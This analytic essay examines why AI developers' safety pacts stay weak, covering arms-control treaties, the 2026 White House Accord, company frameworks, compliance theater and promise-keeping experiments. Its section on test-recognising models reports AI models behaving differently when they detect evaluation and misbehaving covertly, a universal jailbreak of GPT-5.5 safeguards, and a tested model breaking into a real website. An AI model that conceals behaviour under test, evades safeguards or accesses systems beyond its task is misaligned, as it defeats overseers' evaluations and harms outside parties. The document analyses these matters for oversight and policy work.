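The treaty's ban stops almost exactly where outside detection became difficult, as the bargaining account predicts. But two governments that badly wanted a complete ban could presumably have compromised on five inspections. The American military chiefs supported the partial treaty on condition that a vigorous underground testing programme continued, so inspection was probably both a real obstacle and a convenient one. Verification later improved, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provided for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. It has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

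The second case is the 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Satellites could count silos, so neither side needed inspectors. But satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

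The United States and the Soviet Union were both moving to missiles that could each deliver several warheads to different targets. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, so its 1,054 land-based launchers carried about 2,150 warheads. Its submarines received 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each. By common estimates, the US strategic arsenal grew from under 6,000 warheads in 1972 to over 9,000 by the end of the decade, while the Soviet arsenal roughly doubled from about 2,500.

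Verification explains why the agreement counted launchers, but it explains less well why the agreement did not limit multiple warheads. In 1970 the Americans, who had already tested missiles with multiple warheads, proposed to ban further tests and deployment, with on-site inspection. The Soviets, who had not tested theirs, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Each proposal would have helped the side that made it. A ban on flight tests alone would have been fairly easy to check, since each country could watch the other's test flights by radar, but it would have preserved the American lead.

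SALT II, signed in 1979, set a rule for counting warheads without looking inside missiles. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying the largest number tested. A pact between AI developers could similarly treat every model above a certain size as dangerous unless tests showed otherwise. This would sometimes be unfair, but it would replace the hard question of whether a model is dangerous with the easier one of how large it is. SALT II never entered into force, because the Senate stopped considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

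### Legal force, depth and monitoring

Negotiators trade verification against other features of an agreement. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala (2005) distinguishes three features: whether an agreement is legally binding, how deep it is (how far it changes what the parties would have done anyway), and how much monitoring and enforcement it provides for. A government that fears breaking a binding treaty may protect itself by promising less or by keeping the monitoring weak. Raustiala therefore warns against assuming that a treaty is better than a nonbinding pledge. Governments may promise more in a pledge, because failing to meet it has milder consequences.

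The SALT interim agreement fits this pattern. It was binding and well monitored, but it required little change, at least from the United States, which had no plans to build more launchers.

AI companies seem to make the same trade inside their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet legal definitions, such as training compute thresholds. OpenAI also keeps its voluntary Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has two documents, one written for California's SB 53 and one for itself. thezvi takes this as a sign that the company will write one submission for the law and another "for real". The voluntary document can be more ambitious because a regulator can't fine the company for falling short of it.

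This suggests that rivals who insist on a legally binding pact may lose depth even where checking is easy. But Raustiala is writing about states, which nobody can force to sign. A government can impose rules on companies without their consent, so for companies the trade-off applies mainly to what they sign voluntarily.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a short text also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. The accord centres on four "layers of controls and audits".

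| Clause | Who could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robust internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats | An outside auditor with access | What counts as robust |
| Models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | A victim who notices, or an auditor with the logs | How hard the company must look |
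| An internal team makes sure the controls work and problems are fixed | Staff and auditors | Whether the team can overrule managers |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Anyone can check that one exists, if the company names it | Access, duration, payment and publication |
| An independent board committee receives reports and sees that problems are fixed | Anyone can check that one exists, if the company publishes its committees | What the committee sees and does |
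| Companies meet regularly to set standards and best practices | The other signatories | Whether they ever agree on a standard |
| It "may make sense" to turn these steps into law | Nobody, since it promises nothing | Everything |

The easiest clauses to check are about whether a particular body exists. For example, anyone could confirm that OpenAI had named four outside assessors. The first two clauses are the closest to the danger and the hardest to check. The company least sure what its agents are doing would also be the least able to say whether it had complied.

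No clause in the Accord limits the pace of development, sets a dangerous level of capability or requires a company to hold back a model. The text sets no deadlines and does not say what happens after a breach. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not name a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Amodei had called for limits on pace less than three weeks earlier. The Accord left these out but included outside evaluators in a weaker form.

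The Accord also doesn't tie one company's duties to another's. Its preamble makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", so Google's duties would stay the same if xAI ignored the text. As a result, the companies don't have to watch one another, but none of them can use the Accord to reassure a rival.

How much the Accord requires a signatory to change depends on what it was already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI already had a board committee on safety. xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, so the same duties could require it to change more.

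The bargaining account explains only part of the Accord. It explains why there are no limits on pace, since rivals could not see one another's training. But most of the surviving text is hard to check, and it seems to have survived because it was vague. Raustiala's trade-off doesn't help much either. It implies that an agreement with no legal force should have room for ambitious terms, yet the Accord is weak on legal form, monitoring and depth at once, so something else probably held it back. The negotiators have published no drafts, so outsiders can't tell who removed which terms, or whether anyone proposed stronger ones.

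### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

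In place of the pause, the policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. This shifts the policy towards things outsiders can at least partly check, since anyone can see whether a report appeared. thezvi values such reports and says they often reveal embarrassing or alarming facts. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard to fake for a company determined to game the rules.

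The new terms look like what the bargaining account predicts, but Anthropic was not bargaining with anyone. It had made the promise alone and could keep it without seeing inside OpenAI. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous capabilities had proved harder to measure than it expected, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness, and a single company could not achieve the strongest security on its own. It could also see, without any inspection, that its rivals were not slowing down. They had signed a similar promise at Seoul, with thresholds that each company set for itself, so doubts about whether they would keep it may have contributed.

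Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued in the meantime, and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if its security and alignment work was not ready. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making the next one more capable. It will use the model for safety and security work during that time.

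Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic will try on its own. This is good evidence for the argument's first premise, that a developer will accept more if its rivals must do the same. But it doesn't show whether the obstacle is verification or simple reluctance to fall behind, since a law would solve both.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A company may hold back for six weeks and still refuse to promise to do so again. Amodei also writes, in a parenthesis, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is close to the old promise, but it depends on what the managers believe, and no outsider could show that they had reached that belief.

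Secrecy still limits how much outsiders can learn about Anthropic's pace. According to a TechCrunch report that Diario TI cites, METR found that the company's progress on capabilities had almost doubled in a year, mostly because it was using its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. A pact on pace would need this kind of evidence.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

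OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals openly with the possibility that a rival will be less careful. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. The line drew criticism when OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported. But the full clause is stricter than it sounds, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

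1. It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
3. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Outsiders could easily check the second condition. They could partly check the third, depending on what OpenAI shared. Only OpenAI would judge the first, and its leadership makes the final decision, which its board can reverse. Even the trigger is partly hidden from OpenAI, which could attack a rival's released model to test whether it refuses dangerous requests but couldn't see how well the rival protects the model's weights.

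Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100. OpenAI and another developer with the same clause score 80, and a third developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. The first two could then drop to 41, as long as they judged that this added little risk. The third condition stops them from undercutting each other below 41, but that limit depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer.

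In the bargaining account, A and B each drop a term if they can't see what the other is doing. Under OpenAI's clause, however, the company must confirm that a rival has been careless before it may relax its safeguards, so they stay in place when it doesn't know. Better monitoring of rivals could therefore weaken OpenAI's safeguards if it revealed that a rival had none.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, describes making serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It cites OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which OpenAI says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The essay is the most direct support any developer has given for the verification explanation, but OpenAI also wants to persuade rivals to accept shared limits, and it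 did pause without knowing whether anyone else would.

The clause may not survive the framework rewrite that OpenAI announced in August. The 2025 text also says that OpenAI will halt further development of a model at the critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra that summer, and its *Path to Astra* described safeguards for the model on 1 September. Whether that post counts as specifying them is a matter of interpretation.

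### Other reasons for weak terms

Commercial pressure is the most obvious rival explanation. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). The listing came nine months after the company dropped its pause pledge, so it can't have been the immediate cause, but Anthropic had long been competing for money and customers.

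Terms that are burdensome but easy to check, such as a minimum period for outside testing, help distinguish commercial pressure from a verification problem. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio says that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra before release, but that it got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Anyone with the dates could check a 20-day rule, and the tester would see little more of OpenAI's secrets in 20 days than in four. Neither difficulty of checking nor secrecy therefore explains why the Accord has no such rule. The wish to release models quickly would explain it well, unless nobody thought to propose one.

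Amodei expected commercial pressure to affect even the easily checked terms. In June 2025 he argued that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as their models grew more powerful, so a law might be needed to keep them doing it, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. If agreements shrank only because some terms are hard to check, publication should be the last commitment companies drop. Stanford's transparency scores fell in 2025, which suggests that it may not be, though part of the fall came from harder questions.

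Companies may also have revised their commitments because they learned something. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared their if-then commitments to early versions of a product, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves. On this view, revisions are healthy, and critics should look at whether companies list their open questions and eventually resolve them. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and his account fits the company's statement that capabilities were hard to measure. It fits less well with a revision that removes the most demanding promise, unless the company also came to think that pausing alone would do no good. Amodei does say that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, but this belief about rivals would probably weaken if he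 could see that they had paused too. Changed beliefs and poor verification can therefore be parts of the same explanation.

Competition law affects agreements between companies much more than it affects their own policies. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals hold certain safety conversations. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that this would let the leading companies cut spending without fear of being overtaken. It points out that railway cartels once lobbied for published rates to expose members who secretly cut their prices. Published compute figures could likewise expose cheating in either a safety pact or a cartel. Fear of an antitrust case may be one reason why the Accord commits the companies only to meet and discuss standards, but it cannot explain why Anthropic weakened a promise it had made alone.

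The government's attitude matters most for the Accord, since the president took part in the talks. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had placed requirements on AI developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes how he set up a review of models before release in June 2026, but made it voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

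But companies help shape what governments want. Diario TI, again citing TechCrunch, mentions a draft bill by Anthropic that came to light in October and would have overridden state laws on AI. Amodei's November essay argues that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. If companies lobby for weak rules, government opposition partly results from commercial pressure.

These explanations overlap, but each predicts something that the others do not:

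| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Poor verification | Companies refuse a term, then accept it soon after someone finds a cheap and discreet way to check it |
| Commercial pressure | Companies also refuse costly terms that anyone could check |
| Changed beliefs | Companies publish new evidence before they revise, and tighten some terms while loosening others |
| Competition law | Rivals sign stricter terms after receiving a legal exemption, with no better monitoring |
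| Government opposition | Terms become stricter when a different party takes control, with no better monitoring |

The present evidence favours no single row. The minimum testing period is strong evidence for commercial pressure, and the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows only that companies fear their rivals. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may test the last row. The result will be hard to interpret, because embedded evaluators will also have been at work by then and monitoring will have improved.

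OpenAI's proposal for common limits may provide a cleaner test. Companies could exceed a numerical limit, measured by perplexity, only if people could monitor the models well enough. The essay acknowledges that interpreting such standards will require some judgement, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that it leaves open how anyone would enforce them. If the bargaining account is right, a signed version would keep the numerical limit but make the monitoring condition vague. If commercial pressure matters more, the companies would set the limit at a level that none of them expected to reach soon.

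## Compliance theater: meeting the checked term and missing its purpose

Compliance theater is conduct that meets the letter of a checked term but not its purpose. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, sign a pact that contains only terms they can check, such as a duty to publish test results. A, customers and journalists will then judge B by its published results. This gives B a reason to publish more and better tests, as the pact intends, but also a reason to take people off safety work that outsiders don't see. Compliance theater can therefore leave a company less careful than it was before the pact, even if the company never lies.

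### How measured work drives out unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a dispute about teachers' pay to illustrate the problem. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, expecting teachers to work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the tested skills and drop what the tests missed, such as curiosity and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right, even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

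In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and a principal benefits from all of them but can reward only what she can measure. Two tasks are substitutes if more work on one makes work on the other more costly, for example because both use up the same working day. When one task is measurable and the other is not, the best reward for the measured task is

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + an allowance for risk)

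B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort falls for each extra unit of measured effort. The allowance for risk grows with the noise in the measurement and with the agent's dislike of uncertain income. If every extra hour of drilling takes an hour away from writing practice, and the hour of writing practice was worth more, the numerator is negative. The principal should then not reward test scores, even though higher scores are valuable in themselves.

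In an AI version with invented numbers, B has 100 staff-weeks for safety work on its next model. It can use them for evaluations that it will publish, or for unpublished investigation, such as following up strange behaviour that no test was designed to catch. The safety value of the work is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together, so 50 weeks of each gives √2,500, or 50. B cares about safety and would choose that split if nobody were watching. The pact then adds a reward worth 0.75 points to B for each week of published work, because that work makes rivals and customers trust B more.

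| Weeks on published evaluations | Weeks on investigation | Safety value | Safety value plus reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

B now does best with 80 weeks of published work and 20 of investigation. Its published output has risen by 60%, but its safety work is worth a fifth less. B has kept every term of the pact, and A, which sees only the published evaluations, will conclude that B has become more careful.

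The loss depends on B having only 100 staff-weeks. If the pact persuades B to hire more safety staff and B keeps the 80/20 division, the safety value returns to 50 at 125 staff-weeks and rises with further hiring. A company that did no investigation before the pact has no investigation to lose. The two kinds of work may also complement each other, because an odd test result gives the investigators a place to start. C₁₂ is then negative, so the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus and a stronger reward for testing is better. The tasks probably compete in the weeks before a release, when the same few people do both, and complement each other more over a year.

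Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is attentive and gives good advice. If the job is worthless to her without that attention, the best contract pays him a flat sum with no bonus for speed. This result depends on their assumption that people will do some work without extra pay. B would split its weeks evenly without any reward, so a flat arrangement suits it. A developer that does safety work only under pressure would do none under that arrangement, and A can't easily tell which sort of company B is.

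Their other suggestion is to give the two tasks to different people. Workers with easily measured jobs can then have strong incentives, while those with hard-to-measure jobs get steady pay and no reason to neglect their work. B could pay outside testers from a separate budget to run the published evaluations, leaving its own 100 weeks free for investigation. B might still cut investigation to pay for testing, but it would have to do so openly, in a signed decision.

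### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

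The codes required companies to set up procedures but let each company decide how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the duty to reduce waste by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

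King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies, using the emissions data that US factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty.

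Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies only on the few that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

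The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but only among non-members. One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

Their explanation for the members' poor performance differs from the multitask model's. They describe a shared standard as a smoke screen that makes companies look alike, so outsiders can't pick out the careless ones and press them to improve. A careless company gains the most from joining, since membership protects it if something goes wrong. The White House Accord could have a similar effect, because six signatures don't show a customer whose controls work.

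King and Lenox suggest that such programmes need penalties from "informed outsiders". They point to the nuclear power industry as a contrast, where the industry's own safety body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

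*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see when companies that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities followed through more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They also followed through more often when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to go away.

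Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. In a pact among AI developers, the signatory that most worries the others would therefore probably change least. Regulators don't choose at random whom to watch, so the study can't fully separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of whatever prompted it. Still, it gives developers a reason to prefer steady monitoring of everyone over a one-off pledge that politicians extract after a scandal.

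### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen deliberately sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limits on nitrogen oxides only in the laboratory. Cars are tested there on rollers, with nobody turning the steering wheel. Software in the cars used signs like these, along with speed, engine running time and air pressure, to detect a test and switch the pollution controls fully on. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

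Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by testing three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens, which exceeded the emissions limit by factors of 15 to 35 and 5 to 20. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and even recalled cars to fix the supposed fault. It admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

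The laboratory test had been accurate for honest manufacturers, but it became useless for Volkswagen's cars because the company knew exactly what the test looked like and the rule it had to satisfy was about results on that test.

### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under emissions tests because someone wrote software to make them do so, but an AI model may come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. In one 2025 OpenAI training run, which the company studied with Apollo Research, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true share may have been higher, because the model could have recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

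A hypothetical model misbehaves in 10% of attempts when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If the share of tests it recognises rose from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 9.8% to 7.9%. The developer could truthfully report that measured misbehaviour had fallen by about a fifth, although the model's conduct outside tests had not changed.

Recognising a test does change how a model behaves, though the size of the effect varies. In 2025, experiments by Apollo and OpenAI also found that it reduces covert misbehaviour. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by WUSF, thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe no one is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less worried in the same report. He sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any goal beyond the task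 at hand. If he is right, a test that the model recognises gives an inaccurate result, but the model isn't using it to hide a plan.

A sound test can also cover the wrong version of a product. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute rated the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. The institute also tested the safeguards OpenAI relied on to stop ordinary users from getting help with attacks, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards generally. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity attacks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not run the tests it needed to check that configuration.

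Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word. That is a fair description of the final safeguards, but the testing was more than theater, because the institute found a serious flaw and OpenAI responded to it. OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, and the jailbreak may not have defeated those measures. If a pact had required only "testing by a government institute before release", OpenAI would have complied whether or not its repair worked. The term would have to require the institute to test the version that customers get, and to test again after any change to the safeguards.

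Written policies can also diverge from practice. Anthropic has two frameworks, which thezvi reads as one for the law and one "for real". Having two does not prove such a gap, but they would be compliance theater if managers deciding on a release consulted neither, or if the legal one promised so little that nobody could breach it. An outsider could find out by asking managers which document they consulted in the last difficult decision.

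### Three explanations for the same good result

Suppose B reports that its model refused all 200 dangerous requests in a published test. After release, A finds that the model often answers similar requests. B may have deceived everyone, gradually focused its effort on the test, or made an honest measurement error.

| Explanation | What happened at B | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
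| Deception | Managers added a filter for the test and removed it afterwards | Instructions to remove the filter, and staff who knew |
| Drift of effort | Staff perfected the 200 requests and stopped looking for new ones | A genuine result, and a shrinking budget for other work |
| Honest measurement error | Someone loaded the wrong settings, or the model recognised the test | Surprised staff, and a mistake that sometimes makes B look worse |

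All three look the same to A. Volkswagen's deception passed for a technical fault for more than a year. The same incentive can produce both deception and drift. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating, while opponents of test-based pay worried mostly that teachers would narrow their courses.

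Independent testers also make honest errors. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, had told the models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had connected them. The invented target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Anyone who had asked Irregular beforehand whether the test was isolated would have received a sincere but wrong answer.

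Even a test that goes to plan may not measure the product the public uses. During an evaluation in July, the UK institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure what the model itself could do. That is the right way to measure ability, but the public version is less dangerous than the result alone would suggest. A test with the filters on would underestimate what a thief could do with the stored model.

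A's response should depend on this distinction. If A treats an honest error as cheating and leaves the pact, it ends an agreement that both sides were keeping. Treating deception as an error, however, encourages more deception. Drift is harder to handle because B has broken no term and may not have noticed the change. A's best response is probably to renegotiate the terms.

### What each remedy can catch

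Unannounced checks work best against deception that depends on knowing when the inspector will come. Testing Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads was in effect such a check. AI developers now decide when outsiders test their models. WUSF quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, as saying that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A pact could instead give testers standing access, so that they could start whenever they liked.

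Surprising B's staff would not be enough if the model recognises the test from its content. The tester would need tasks that look like ordinary use, or samples of real use, which raise concerns about customers' privacy. Unannounced checks do little about honest errors, because surprise does not correct a faulty set-up. They help with drift only if the tester may ask about any part of B's safety work. Surprise visits limited to the published evaluations make B care about those evaluations even more.

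Letting the auditor choose the samples addresses selective reporting, one of the easiest forms of deception. Suppose B runs 40 tests, gets alarming results on three, and publishes 20. If B chooses the 20, readers may see none of the alarming results. If the auditor draws them at random, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. This method requires a complete list of B's tests and an auditor who isn't hoping for another contract from B.

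Sampling can reduce drift too. The auditor could pick ten strange events from B's monitoring logs and ask what staff did about each. Since B couldn't know which ten she would pick, it would have a reason to follow up on every strange event, and part of the unmeasured work would become measurable. She could also catch some honest errors by testing the version customers use instead of a copy prepared for her. She would not catch a flaw in the test, because it would affect every sample alike.

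The most direct remedy for drift is to give auditors access to a developer's process as well as its outputs. In the earlier example, A's auditor could see from staffing records that investigation had shrunk from 50 weeks to 20 while the published evaluations multiplied, and she could ask the investigators what they had stopped doing. This access also helps catch honest errors, because an outsider who reads the test settings may notice that they differ from the product's. It is less effective against deception, since people who plan a fraud can falsify records, though they then have to keep those records consistent.

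Companies can also follow process requirements just for show. Responsible Care consisted almost entirely of duties about process, and companies could follow its codes without polluting less. If auditors count the weeks that B spends on investigation, B can assign 50 weeks of junior staff time to it and log every hour. The auditor has to read some of the investigations and judge whether they were any good, which takes expertise, and two competent auditors may disagree. King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's shortcomings only because factories had to report their emissions, and no trade association controlled those reports. AI has no equivalent yet. Incident reports from victims such as Hugging Face come closest.

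Penalties for misstatement deter deception but do little to prevent drift. In the example, B published 80 weeks of real evaluations and said nothing false. Penalties may even make honest errors harder to find, because a company penalized for every wrong statement has reason to say less and to stop looking for its own mistakes. California's SB 53 is meant to avoid this by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A court must then decide whether B was honest, which requires the same internal evidence that outsiders lacked.

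The size of a penalty matters as much as its wording. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, but only after someone had measured its cars outside the laboratory. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. If a developer thinks the state has a 25% chance of proving a single false statement, the expected fine is at most $250,000, not counting any damage to its reputation. That is less than the cheapest grade of audit in Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which costs at least $300,000.

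## What force an unverifiable promise still has

A company can keep a promise that nobody outside it can check. The argument's first premise, that developers keep costly commitments only if they expect their rivals to do the same, leaves little room for this. Suppose developer B promises developer A that no automated grader will read the chains of thought of B's models, and A cannot find out whether B keeps the promise. B might still keep it for reasons that don't depend on what A does. Its managers might feel bound by their word, fear losing staff or attracting a regulator's attention, or find that the company's own rules make it hard to change course.

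### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether a promise changes behaviour when nobody can enforce it or tell if it was broken. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a single anonymous game. The first player could stay out, which gave each player $5, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. The first player then received $12 unless the die came up 1. A first player who got nothing therefore could not tell whether the partner had been selfish or the roll unlucky.

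In some sessions the second player could send a written message beforehand. The share of second players who chose to roll was 67% in these sessions and 44% in sessions without messages, though a purely selfish player would take the $14 whatever he had written. In another version, where staying out paid each player $7, the share rose from 25% to 49% with messages. Messages from the first player to the second had no such effect.

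Among the second players who could send a message, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who did not promise. Part of that gap may arise because people who already mean to cooperate have more reason to promise. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem.

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated this motive from a wish to keep one's own word. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs, and most of them promised to roll if they were randomly chosen to decide. He then gave half of the deciding players a new partner. These players knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received from someone else. The partners knew only that a switch was possible.

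Players who had made a promise rolled in 73% of cases when they faced the person they had promised. When they faced someone who had received the same promise from another player, they rolled in only 54%, although they thought both kinds of partner expected about the same of them. That is close to the 52% among players who kept their partner and had promised nothing. People felt bound by their own promises to a particular person.

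The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* reports a pair of field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. Among those who promised to pay back at least half of €4, 63% did so, though breaking the promise had no foreseeable consequences. In a control group that only decided whether to return money, 22% did.

All of this gives some reason to expect managers to keep promises that no rival can check. But players in Charness and Dufwenberg's game gained four dollars by breaking a promise, and a developer may gain millions by skipping a safety measure. Companies also outlast the people who make promises for them. A new chief executive is in much the same position as Vanberg's switched players, because the public is relying on a promise that someone else made.

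### When a team makes the promise

Companies also differ from individuals because people in them decide together. In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) ran the game with the same payoffs, using individuals in some sessions and two-person teams in others. Teammates discussed every decision in a private chat, and each earned the full payoff.

| | Individuals | Teams |
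|---|---|---|
| Second players who clearly promised to roll | 57% | 56% |
| Kept that promise | 60% | 27% |
| Rolled when nobody could send messages | 26% | 21% |

Teams promised as readily as individuals did, but promising made them hardly more likely to roll. First movers, who were also teams in these sessions, believed the promises anyway, and the share who trusted their partners rose from 30% to 53% when messages were possible. A first mover earns $10 on average if the partner rolls, so trusting a promise with a 60% chance of being kept is worth $6, compared with $5 for staying out. Trusting a team's promise was worth only $2.70.

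One explanation for why teams cooperate less than individuals is that teammates care more about each other's earnings than about the other side's. Nielsen and colleagues tested this by letting one member decide alone while a silent teammate received the same payoff. Cooperation was then higher than among individuals, so concern for a teammate does not seem to be the cause. The researchers think talking contributes to the lower cooperation because teammates support each other in making the selfish choice.

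A colleague at an AI developer could easily supply such support by arguing that the rival is surely cheating too. If the result carries over, a promise about training might be safer with one named manager who has to decide and sign than with a committee. However, students playing for $14 are weak evidence about a company board, and a company, unlike those teams, has employees who know what it promised and may object.

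### Staff, recruits and customers

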